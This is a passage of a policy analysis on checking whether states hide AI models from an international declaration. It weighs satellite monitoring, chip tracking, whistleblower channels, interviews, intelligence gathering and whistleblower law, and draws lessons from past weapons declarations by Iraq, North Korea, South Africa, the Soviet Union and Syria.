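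Daley distinguishes a secret cluster, which inspectors have to find, from a distributed run, which may use chips they already know about. The difficulty with a distributed run is recognising that its separate jobs belong to one project. If all the sites are declared, inspectors would have to compare computing records across companies and look for models that descend from a common checkpoint.

### Would anyone find a large hidden cluster?

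Researchers disagree about how visible a large cluster would be. Daley calls a big frontier training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", because it needs chips, power and coordination. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal too little about the number and type of chips inside a building, or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists considers images valuable for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity, though it agrees that they can't show the chips. Baker and colleagues, who include Heim, treat images and inspections as supplements to stronger methods such as tracking chips from the factory.

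Much of this disagreement depends on the size of the cluster. A new gigawatt campus would be very hard to hide from a rival with its own satellites. There is much less reason to think the rival would spot 45 megawatts in a converted building, and even less to think it would spot 100 small sites. Yet 45 megawatts is enough to train a frontier model. On the public evidence, finding no suspicious buildings would not rule out a hidden training run of that size.

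The chip count is currently too uncertain to fill the gap. A register of nearly all chips, checked by random visits, could make it difficult to divert tens of thousands of them. Until one exists, spies and intercepted communications may be more likely than satellites to find a cluster of this size.

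## Hearing from people who would know

A small post-training project uses too few chips for satellites or chip records to reveal it reliably. But people have to order the work, prepare the data, run the training and test the result. If a state secretly makes a declared model better at hacking, these people may be the checking state's only realistic source of evidence.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) compares 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned AI research, and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be best at finding secret projects. Neither needs new technology. Baker and colleagues agree that whistleblower programmes are simple to set up, but think their reliability is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

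### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers that introduced three well-known models. The last column of the table assumes that each contributor has a 1% chance of reporting a secret.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 | 99.5% |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 | Over 99.99% |

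The counts aren't strictly comparable, because each company decides whom to list. They probably leave out many others who might know something, such as data-centre and supplier staff.

The chances in the table come from a simple formula. If each of n informed people reports with probability p, and they decide independently, then

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows about a secret model has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of detection is 95% with 300 such people but less than 10% with 10. A company that used a secret frontier model for its everyday research would probably have closer to 300 people who knew. A defence ministry that fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model might have closer to 10. Insiders matter most for detecting small projects, but those projects also have the fewest insiders.

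The number of people who would know also depends on what the state is hiding. A secret data centre involves builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers of chips and power, and staff who handle contracts and payments. A secret post-training job in a declared data centre may involve only a few engineers, the officials who ordered it and perhaps the people who manage the chips. The people who use the finished model would also know about it, and a state would get little benefit from a cyberattack model without such users.

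A state that had to defeat monitoring equipment would also need specialists in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in that field, including graduate students. The checking state might be able to offer most of the leading researchers a chance to talk.

### When everyone has the same reason to stay quiet

The formula's estimates are too optimistic for large groups because colleagues don't decide independently. A government can choose loyal people, watch them all and threaten them all with the same punishment. If these measures work on one person, they will probably work on most of the others.

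Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government's controls work well, in which case each person's chance of reporting is only 0.01%, and that otherwise it is 1.99%. The average is still 1%, but the probability of detection with 300 people falls from 95% to 51%. With 1,254 people it is only 56%, because adding more people helps very little if they are all too loyal or frightened to talk. With 10 people it hardly changes, at about 9%.

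American AI staff sometimes speak out, as the people who told Axios about unreleased models did. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

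These people were warning their own public about danger. An engineer who believes a secret model protects the country has much less reason to tell a rival about it, so people would probably use a treaty channel less often than the American cases suggest. Those cases are also weak evidence about China, where speaking out is riskier.

An agreement could change what some people see as their duty. IFP reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to pace automated AI development. Some of them might see reporting a hidden model as keeping their country's promise. Scher suggests that leaders say publicly that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. In 1973, the director of the CIA set a precedent by ordering all employees to report activities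 outside the agency's charter. The replies filled almost 700 pages, so a clear instruction from the top can bring out a great deal of information, though those employees were reporting to their own director rather than to anyone outside the agency.

### A reporting channel under a treaty

A person will report a missing model only if they realise it is missing, are willing to say so, and can get the message through. If the chances of these are 50%, 4% and 50%, the overall chance is 1%. A good channel could raise the first and third to 90% without changing anyone's loyalty. Each person's chance of reporting would then be about 3.2%, and the chance of detection with 10 such people would rise from under 10% to 28%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a channel could help a good deal even if it makes nobody more willing to report.

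Baker and colleagues describe most of the parts of such a channel. For a capability declaration, it could work as follows.

1. **Agree on who should take part.** The declaring state lists the relevant staff. The checking state compares the list with published papers and social media, and asks a few people about their work to see whether they know what someone in that job should. If the host sends impostors, any of them could reveal the deception.

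2. **Show people the declaration.** Each employee sees the entries for their own organisation. If some details are secret even from the checking state, the employee reads them on a computer that both sides supervise but whose screen neither can see. A digital fingerprint confirms that the file matches the one the host submitted.

3. **Have everyone visit.** Employees go on a rota to a nearby office that the checking state has secured against listening devices. All visits last equally long, so a visit doesn't mark anyone out. At 20 minutes each, 300 visits would take 100 hours.

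4. **Ask narrow questions.** Both states agree on the wording beforehand. An interviewer might ask whether the employee knows of any system missing from the list and where inspectors should look. The employee may not hand over code, data or model weights.

5. **Follow up without exposing the source.** The checking state adds the suspect site to a batch of inspections that includes several others chosen at random.

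6. **Protect and reward the source.** The source stays anonymous, and receives a reward only after inspectors confirm the report independently. Scher suggests offering asylum that extends to the family.

One reason to visit people in person is that encrypted messages don't protect someone whose computer the state controls or whose desk is under a camera. Online channels may still suit people the state watches less closely, such as a supplier's staff. Visiting every employee of a company like TSMC or Amazon's cloud business would also be impractical, since each has around 100,000.

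The rota hides a source among everyone who visits the office, but only until inspectors find the undeclared model. If just 10 people knew about it, the host then has 10 suspects, however many of their colleagues also visited. The host could also leave those 10 off the staff list. Interviewers should therefore ask whether any colleagues have moved to work they can't discuss, since the answers could reveal a team the host didn't declare.

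The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in penalties, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A capability declaration has no comparable fines to share, so rewards would need another source of money. If the rival state paid a source directly, that would look like paying a spy, so the two states could instead contribute equally to a fund run by a third party. The rewards would probably have to be millions of dollars to matter to people with equity like Kokotajlo's.

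### Interviews

Interviews can also expose an omission when nobody wants to report it. Inspectors would question people separately and compare their answers with each other and with the company's records. They could ask whether the list is complete, and also which model each person used for their hardest work in the week of the declaration. An honest employee can answer the second question easily, but a group hiding a model has to agree on a false answer and make sure the computing logs support it.

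The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are both likely to be effective and could test many kinds of claim. Scher suggests that the employee's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But an official who can hear the answers will also discourage honest ones, so it would be better for the official to watch through soundproof glass.

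Choosing interviewees at random would work badly against a small project. If 10 of a company's 3,000 employees know about a hidden model and inspectors interview 60 at random, they have about an 18% chance of meeting at least one of the 10. If each of the 10 has a 20% chance of giving something away when interviewed, the chance of detection is only about 4%. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on people who would probably know, such as those who lead post-training, schedule the chips or run capability tests.

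Lie detectors would not solve the problem. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. If a test wrongly flagged 15% of truthful people, it would flag 45 of 300 honest employees. Scher would fund research into better methods and use even weak signals as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the technology. Their concern seems justified, since an accurate lie detector would also help a state find the employees who had informed on that state.

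An easier option is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no undeclared model exists. Scher expects this to be ineffective against a highly competent state, which could choose the signers. The checking state should be able to choose the signers after the company has submitted its list.

### What the law protects now

Existing and proposed laws protect some people who report AI dangers or violations, but they all have domestic or EU recipients in mind.

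| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national or EU authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |
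| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Employees and contractors | Legal violations, security lapses, or a substantial and specific danger | The employer, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Users of public services | Breaches of the rules | Chinese authorities |

SB 53 would do little to protect someone who reports a missing model. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Omitting a model from a declaration to China would not by itself meet that threshold or break the law. An engineer who post-trains models also may not count as safety staff. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The remaining protections may not last, because a Senate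 draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Scher and colleagues note that the EU's protection for whistleblowers follows from Recital 172 of the AI Act. This protection covers more people than SB 53, but the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The whistleblower directive also leaves rules on classified information in place.

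US federal law has no single whistleblower statute. The statute for government employees covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but private employees are generally protected only if they report a particular kind of wrongdoing. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, may protect staff at listed companies if their report concerns securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

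The bill before Congress would bar employers from firing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting people who report AI dangers. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when its sponsors also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In September a coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" but did not include whistleblower protection in its minimum demands.

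All the outside recipients listed in the House version on congress.wiki are American. The bill also covers reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI. So if an engineer gave China details of a secret model, the bill might protect a colleague who reported the engineer.

China's rules give users of public AI services a right to complain, but this does little to help an engineer on a secret project. China also pays people for reports about national security, but the rewards are for exposing spies and similar threats.

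### When telling a rival is a crime

A US official who gives a foreign government classified information about a military model could face life in prison, and in some cases death, under the Espionage Act. Treason would be a less likely charge, because US law limits it to waging war against the country or helping its enemies. In China, people who illegally supply state secrets or intelligence to foreign organisations can face up to life in prison, or death in the most serious cases.

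Discussing a company's unreleased model with a rival can be legally risky even if the model isn't classified. US law allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. It protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to report a suspected crime, but only if they go to a lawyer or an American official. Scher and colleagues also describe export rules that can require a licence before a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States. The fact that a model exists is probably not controlled technology, but an explanation of how engineers trained it might be.

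A treaty channel would therefore need new law in both countries. Each could pass a law letting any employee, including those with security clearance, answer the agreed questions at the agreed office without committing a crime. Military agencies would object, because even the location of a secret project can be classified. If the two states had openly excluded military cyberattack systems, these laws could leave those systems out too. That would make the laws easier to accept, but they would not help to find the systems most likely to exceed the declared best.

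A legal exception also protects informants only if the government that grants it honors it. A state that has decided to break the agreement can punish an informant on another charge, and outsiders may not be able to tell the real reason. This is difficult even in an ordinary workplace dispute. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Scher and colleagues include asylum in their draft treaty and note that nuclear safeguards do not protect informants from their own governments.

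### Who should receive the reports

| Recipient | Legal risk to the employee | Could expose a company's concealment? | Could expose the state's concealment? | Would the rival believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home regulator | Lowest | Yes | Hardly ever | Only with other evidence |
| Neutral body | High without a new legal exception | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it helps run the body |
| Rival state | Highest | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, though it may suspect a trap |

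The home regulator is the best place to start because it could run a reporting channel without a treaty, and most reports about companies would let the government correct its list before the rival noticed anything. As with the companies' answers, the government could give the rival a digital fingerprint of the reports. But if the government itself ordered the concealment, an employee's report to the regulator would alert the people responsible.

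A neutral body seems the best recipient for that case. American and Chinese officials could oversee it jointly, with interviewers from countries that both accept. The checking state could still help secure the building. The body would tell the checking state which sites to inspect, but not who had named them. The body would need strong protection, because a list of its sources would be valuable to both governments.

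The checking state would learn the most if employees reported to it directly, but few governments would legalise reports to a rival. An employee who made them would effectively be a spy, and would need the kind of protection that intelligence agencies give their sources.

### False reports and planted informants

Even an honest state would face some false reports. If 3,000 people visited the office and one in 500 was mistaken or malicious, the body would receive six false reports in each round. An employee might mistake a new checkpoint of a declared family for a separate model, or want revenge on a manager. Paying only for confirmed reports, as Baker and colleagues suggest, removes the financial reason to invent one. The body should also ask for details that inspectors can check, such as the model's internal name, the chips it used and the training dates.

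A declaring state could plant informants. If several of them sent inspectors to empty buildings, the checking state might start to ignore informants' reports. A planted informant could also report a harmless omission to draw attention away from a serious one. The checking state should therefore keep following up other leads after it confirms a report.

The declaring state has reason to worry too. Its rival could have an agent inside a company make a false report to get inspectors into a laboratory. The office would also give the rival private meetings with the country's best engineers, where it could try to recruit spies. Baker and colleagues would let the two states agree on what interviewers may ask, so that companies can learn from their employees if an interviewer presses for trade secrets. Employees should be free to repeat the questions but never have to reveal their answers.

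### Fewer witnesses as AI does more of the work

Whistleblower channels and interviews both depend on AI development needing many people, but it may not need them for much longer. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, according to IFP. In a simple METR forecast, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Scher points out that once AI can do the research, a secret project will need only compute.

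If automation reduced the number of informed people from 300 to 10, each would need a 26% chance of reporting, instead of 1%, to keep the detection probability at 95%. No reward or protection is likely to make carefully chosen loyalists that willing to report. The engineers who prepare post-training data and run experiments may be among the first replaced, so the small projects that most need human witnesses could lose them soonest.

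Some people would still be involved, because leaders would have to approve the project and a new data centre would need builders and technicians. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training from its own copy, but whoever removed it would then know about the violation. This might add only one or two possible witnesses, and the government would choose them.

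## Intelligence, and what past weapons declarations left out

If a state can't get its rival's engineers to visit a treaty office, it can still try to recruit one of them as a spy. It can also intercept their messages, break into their computers, and watch what they buy and where they work. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among their six main ways to check an AI agreement, and unlike most of the others, it may work without the rival's cooperation. But they consider its effectiveness unclear, and other countries would struggle to check what an intelligence agency reports.

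### What a state can learn without permission

| Method | What it might reveal about a hidden model | How the host might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human sources | That the model exists, what it is for and how well it scores | Keep the team small, or feed false stories to suspected spies |
| Intercepted communications | Orders, test results, and who works with whom | Meet in person and use isolated networks |
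| Cyber access | Computing logs, model names, perhaps the model itself | Keep the project on computers with no outside connection |
| Procurement records | Chips, power equipment, or contracts for training data | Use front companies, or hide small orders in large ones |
| Staff movements | Specialists who change employer or move to a closed site | Leave them in their old jobs on paper |

The last two methods work best against large projects. The hypothetical defence ministry's fine-tuning needed only about 32 chips for 90 days, so its purchases would probably look ordinary. But the ministry's hackers would still have to use the finished model, and a spy among them or an intruder in their network might learn the model's name.

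In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission and correctly guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. A secret AI project would be harder to detect this way, because the leading companies already publish so little about their training methods.

Cyber access could be the most informative method and the most provocative. An intruder who reached a company's computing logs might copy the name of every model the company runs, but might also be able to steal the models. A host that caught the intruder could not tell whether the rival had wanted the names or the models.

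Arms control treaties have made some kinds of spying accepted practice. Scher and colleagues borrow a clause from the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, under which each side uses its own "national technical means" of verification and promises not to interfere with the other's. The term covers satellite images, intercepted signals and other remote sensing, but not bribing an engineer or hacking a laboratory. Two states would also have to agree on what counts as interference for AI, because encrypted traffic and roofs on data centres hinder monitoring, but companies use both for ordinary reasons.

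Countries with weaker intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, as Baker and colleagues suggest, because each would want to catch the other cheating. An international agency probably could not replace national intelligence services. Few governments would let it spy on them, and the IAEA itself has often learned of violations from national agencies.

### Results that no declared model can reproduce

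The checking state may also infer from a hidden model's results that the model exists. If the other country's hackers or scientists achieve something that none of its declared models can match, the checking state has reason to ask whether they used an undeclared one.

A recent example comes from cryptography. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies, working independently, had discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Their researchers were testing unreleased models at the time. The flaws don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

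Suppose the United States had given China a capability declaration that autumn. The statement would not show that the declaration was incomplete, because an unreleased model could still be on the list. A Chinese analyst would want to give the declared models the same problem and see whether any solved it. But the companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the analyst would not know what to ask them.

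Even if an analyst had the details, failing to reproduce a discovery would prove little, because the company might have made thousands of attempts and the analyst could make only a hundred. An impressive discovery may therefore come from a better, undeclared model, or from a declared model with far more chips and some expert help. Two companies separately made such discoveries, which also suggests that a uniquely advanced model isn't required.

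The analyst also couldn't tell whether the models responsible for the discoveries already existed on the date of the declaration. The companies made the discoveries "in recent months" and are keeping the exact dates secret.

The public might never have heard about this. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The centre's technology chief confirmed that it was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. An army that made such a discovery with a secret model would have even more reason to keep quiet, since it might be able to read its rival's messages for as long as the rival didn't know.

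Some clues may get out anyway. The two companies have brought forward their own switch to the newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. A state that had secretly found a weakness would want to protect its own networks too, and a sudden hurry to replace equipment might alert its rival. But a state might also hurry because it feared quantum computers or somebody else's discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of seemingly mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Part of the confusion arose because Anthropic had announced a separate, theoretical attack on the newer standards two days before the US government's warning.

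In July 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published two other cryptographic attacks and named the model that found them, Claude Mythos Preview. A rival with a list of declared models could have checked it for that name. This kind of evidence is easiest to use when the developer wants credit for the work and is therefore willing to name the model.

Cyberattacks are harder to interpret. The victim has to work out who was responsible, and then whether the attackers used a hidden model, a declared one or their own skill. Baker and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell quickly whether a scientific or military advance came from ordinary work, permitted AI or forbidden AI. A state could also avoid visible results by using its hidden model only for AI research. Signs of capability are worth watching for, but they will often appear after the model has caused harm.

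### Five programmes that declarations missed

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons provide a longer record of what states leave out and how others find it.

| Programme | What the state declared | What was missing | What exposed it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Nuclear material and sites that inspectors mostly knew | Uranium enrichment and weapons design | Defectors, photographs, inspections and seized documents | 10 weeks for the main plants, over 4 years for the rest |
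| North Korea, 1992 | Less than 100 grams of separated plutonium | More plutonium, in an unknown amount | Laboratory analysis and US satellite images | A few months, but nobody has settled the amount |
| South Africa, 1991 | Its nuclear material and facilities | The fact that it had built bombs | Its own president | 18 months |
| Soviet Union, from 1975 | No offensive biological programme | A very large one | A defector | 14 years |
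| Syria, 2013 | A chemical stockpile and 26 sites | More weapons, and perhaps over 100 sites | Later attacks, inspectors' questions and a change of government | Over 12 years for the weapons found in 2026 |

### Iraq's expanding list

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that could be used to make nuclear weapons. Iraq's declaration of 27 April listed 23 buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which draws on IAEA reports, shows that Iraq left out its enrichment plants and the sites where it was developing a bomb.

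IAEA inspectors had visited Tuwaitha twice a year before the war without discovering the programme. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the facilities they inspected occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. They were checking that Iraq's declared material was still there, so they learned little about the rest.

An early clue after the war came from Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers. Inspectors noticed a huge power supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets that did not fit that claim. An engineer who had defected then told the Americans about a vast set of electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. American analysts had discounted that method because it had proved slow and inefficient in the 1940s, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*.

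Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were magnets from the machines, just after the first inspectors had left. In late June, inspectors arrived without warning at a military camp, and guards refused to let them in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and spotted a convoy leaving by the back exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and revealed nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

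Inspectors took much longer to uncover what Iraq knew than to find its machinery. In September, a tip from intelligence sources led them to two buildings in Baghdad that held documents on bomb design. Iraq still concealed much of its centrifuge work until August 1995, when General Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons industries, fled to Jordan. According to the United Nations (1995), the government then handed over hundreds of thousands of pages and claimed that Kamel had ordered people to hide the information. Iraq gave the IAEA a draft of its "Full, Final, and Complete Declaration" in March 1996 and revised it more than once over the next two years.

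A hidden AI model is more like those documents than like the magnets, so four years may be the more relevant delay. Iraq's choice of an old enrichment method also suggests that a rival might not build its best model the way one's own companies do. A government might excuse a hidden model by blaming the company that built it, much as Iraq claimed that Kamel had acted alone.

### North Korea's plutonium

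North Korea submitted its first declaration to the IAEA on 4 May 1992. The country showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) recounts how the agency's analysis found that there had been several operations.

The inspectors could work this out because plutonium and the waste from making it contain matching mixtures of isotopes, which are variants of the same element. The declared plutonium did not match the declared waste, which implied that there was more of both that the inspectors had not been shown. In a briefing to the Security Council, the IAEA (1993) compared the two to mismatched gloves, each of which should have a partner somewhere. The inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium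 amounted to grams or kilograms.

US satellite images suggested where the missing waste might be. Agency officials had visited one suspicious building in September 1992 and seen a single storey containing military equipment. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey that the North Koreans had since hidden with landscaping. They had also covered a second site with earth and planted trees on it. The officials dismissed another suspected site after seeing it.

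North Korea refused to let the IAEA take samples at either site, calling both military. On 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its obligations. A decade later, the IAEA still could not confirm that the 1992 declaration was correct and complete. Hiroshima for Peace reports that, as of September 2022, the agency had not had access to any location in the country since April 2009.

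The inspectors therefore discovered within months that something was missing, but never found out how much. Compute accounting could end the same way. Inspectors might find 10²⁵ unexplained operations, and the host could then declare the building a military site and refuse them entry. An agreement should specify in advance what happens after such a refusal. In North Korea's case, the Security Council only "invited" the country to meet its obligations.

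### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then secretly took them apart in 1990 and 1991. The government destroyed about 12,000 documents, according to South African History Online. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material and facilities soon afterwards. The treaty did not require it to mention past weapons.

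In 1991 the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether South Africa's nuclear inventory was complete, and it published its *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* in 1992. Inspectors had begun to suspect a weapons programme, partly because of the country's large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. But President F. W. de Klerk confirmed the programme only on 24 March 1993, when he announced that South Africa had built a "limited nuclear deterrent capability" and then destroyed it.

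*Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), the inspectors' account, reports that the agency added weapons experts to its team after the announcement and widened the team's task to include the former weapons programme. Inspectors had already spent months comparing old operating records with the country's stocks of nuclear material. South Africa cooperated broadly in this work, which most states hiding a weapon would not do.

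The main lesson for AI is that a declaration covering only current models can be complete even if the state deleted its best model last week. The state might still have the training data and methods to recreate that model later. The checking state should therefore also ask what the other state's strongest model of the past year was and what happened to it.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet case is the closest of the five to a secret AI project, because it involved a superpower, a rival that could not force its way in, and equipment with innocent uses. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union promised to have no biological weapons when it joined, and it did not mention an offensive programme in its later voluntary reports to other members. But it had one that employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, an organisation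 that appeared to make civilian drugs and vaccines.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Soviet Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government blamed infected meat, which some respected American scientists found plausible. The outbreak was a sign of hidden capability, but outsiders could not agree on what it meant. An AI result that no declared model could reproduce would be a similar sign.

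The biologist Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to British and American visitors, so outsiders could not confirm that its account was complete.

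This history should lower expectations of whistleblowers. Despite the programme's huge staff, nobody of Pasechnik's rank came forward for 14 years after the convention took effect, presumably because the same secrecy, loyalty and fear affected nearly everyone. But one well-placed defector achieved more than a decade of outside observation had.

### Syria, from 2013 to the present

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack. It declared its stockpile to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversaw the destruction of what Syria had declared. Within about a year, OPCW experts were asking about gaps in the declaration. Chemical attacks continued, and in 2021 the organisation took away Syria's voting rights after finding that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine, according to L'Orient Today.

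The inspectors had known for years that they could not trust Syria's declaration, but they couldn't find what was missing while the government that had hidden it was in power. Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government has opened suspected sites and handed over thousands of documents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*.

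By January 2026, the OPCW had received information about more than 100 possible sites besides the 26 that Syria had declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). In May, a team visited several high-priority undeclared locations and found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In July, the OPCW's council approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stockpile, according to Newsday, and destruction had begun by September. The organisation's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) is one of the monthly reports that the council first ordered in 2013.

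Syria shows how easily a partial success can look complete. The OPCW removed a large and dangerous stockpile, but not the weapons that Syria had never declared.

The United States and China also can't count on events like those that eventually exposed these programmes. Iraq had lost a war and had to accept inspectors, Syria's government fell, and South Africa's president chose to disclose its programme. Of the five cases, only the Soviet one involved a superpower with its government still in place, and it took the longest to uncover.

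### From checking the list to looking for what is missing

Iraq embarrassed the IAEA by developing an undeclared bomb programme while inspectors were confirming that what it had declared was correct. In North Korea and South Africa, the agency then gained experience in testing whether a declaration was complete. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the US national laboratory PNNL, traces the Additional Protocol to these three cases.

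Under the older agreements, a state mainly reported its nuclear material and the facilities that handled it. A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must also describe its uranium mines, relevant research, every building on its nuclear sites, and factories that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to visit on a day's notice, or sometimes two hours', and can wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency compares all this with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and tips from governments.

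If all the evidence is consistent, the agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no indication that the state diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities. By the early 2020s, the agency was reaching this conclusion for about 70 states a year. For states with only an older safeguards agreement, it normally limits its conclusion to declared material.

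An AI inspectorate could adopt similar wording and report "no indication of an undeclared stronger model". That finding would be much weaker than its nuclear equivalent, because inspectors don't yet have a reliable chip register or any test comparable to swipe sampling for uranium. It would also go out of date sooner. The agency usually needs several years to reach its first broader conclusion about a country and then renews it annually, while a developer's best model can change within months.

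North Korea has never accepted the protocol, so the agency has the least access in one of the countries that worry it most. A voluntary AI inspectorate might well have the same problem.

### The weapons that Iraq did not have

By 1998 the IAEA had found no indication that Iraq still had any physical capability to produce useful amounts of weapon-grade material. The agency was careful not to treat this as proof that none existed, and it thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and specimens of important components. This assumption proved correct in 2003, when an Iraqi scientist handed over centrifuge plans and parts that had been buried in a garden for 12 years.

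In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. That December, Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying it had such weapons, and US officials dismissed the denial as more deception. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. After the invasion, a CIA-led team found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

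Bad sources were part of the reason. The Black Vault's *Iraq & Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an introduction to a collection of declassified documents, notes that a key informant later admitted lying. It adds that the Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2008 that the Bush administration had "misrepresented the intelligence" and the threat from Iraq.

Iraq's history of deception made its true denial hard to believe. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping good records, so it could not prove that they were gone. A state that quietly deleted a hidden model and its logs might likewise be unable to convince its rival that the model was gone. It would do better to admit to the model and let inspectors watch the deletion, though they could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

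The error of 2003 also shows why a checking state needs people whose job is to argue that the declaration is complete. Analysts who expect concealment can interpret a missing log, an empty building or a nervous engineer as further proof of it. Between two nuclear powers, a false accusation might not start a war, but it could end the agreement and restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

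### Plutonium leaves traces that a model may not

North Korea's false declaration failed because making plutonium leaves physical evidence. The IAEA told the Security Council that each kilogram of separated plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. That much waste needs a building, although the plutonium itself would fit in a fist. The plutonium's isotopes also show how it was made, and a government cannot change them by decree.

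The same AI training can take very different numbers of chip-hours, so compute that is unaccounted for may have an innocent cause. Isotopes that don't match are much harder to explain away.

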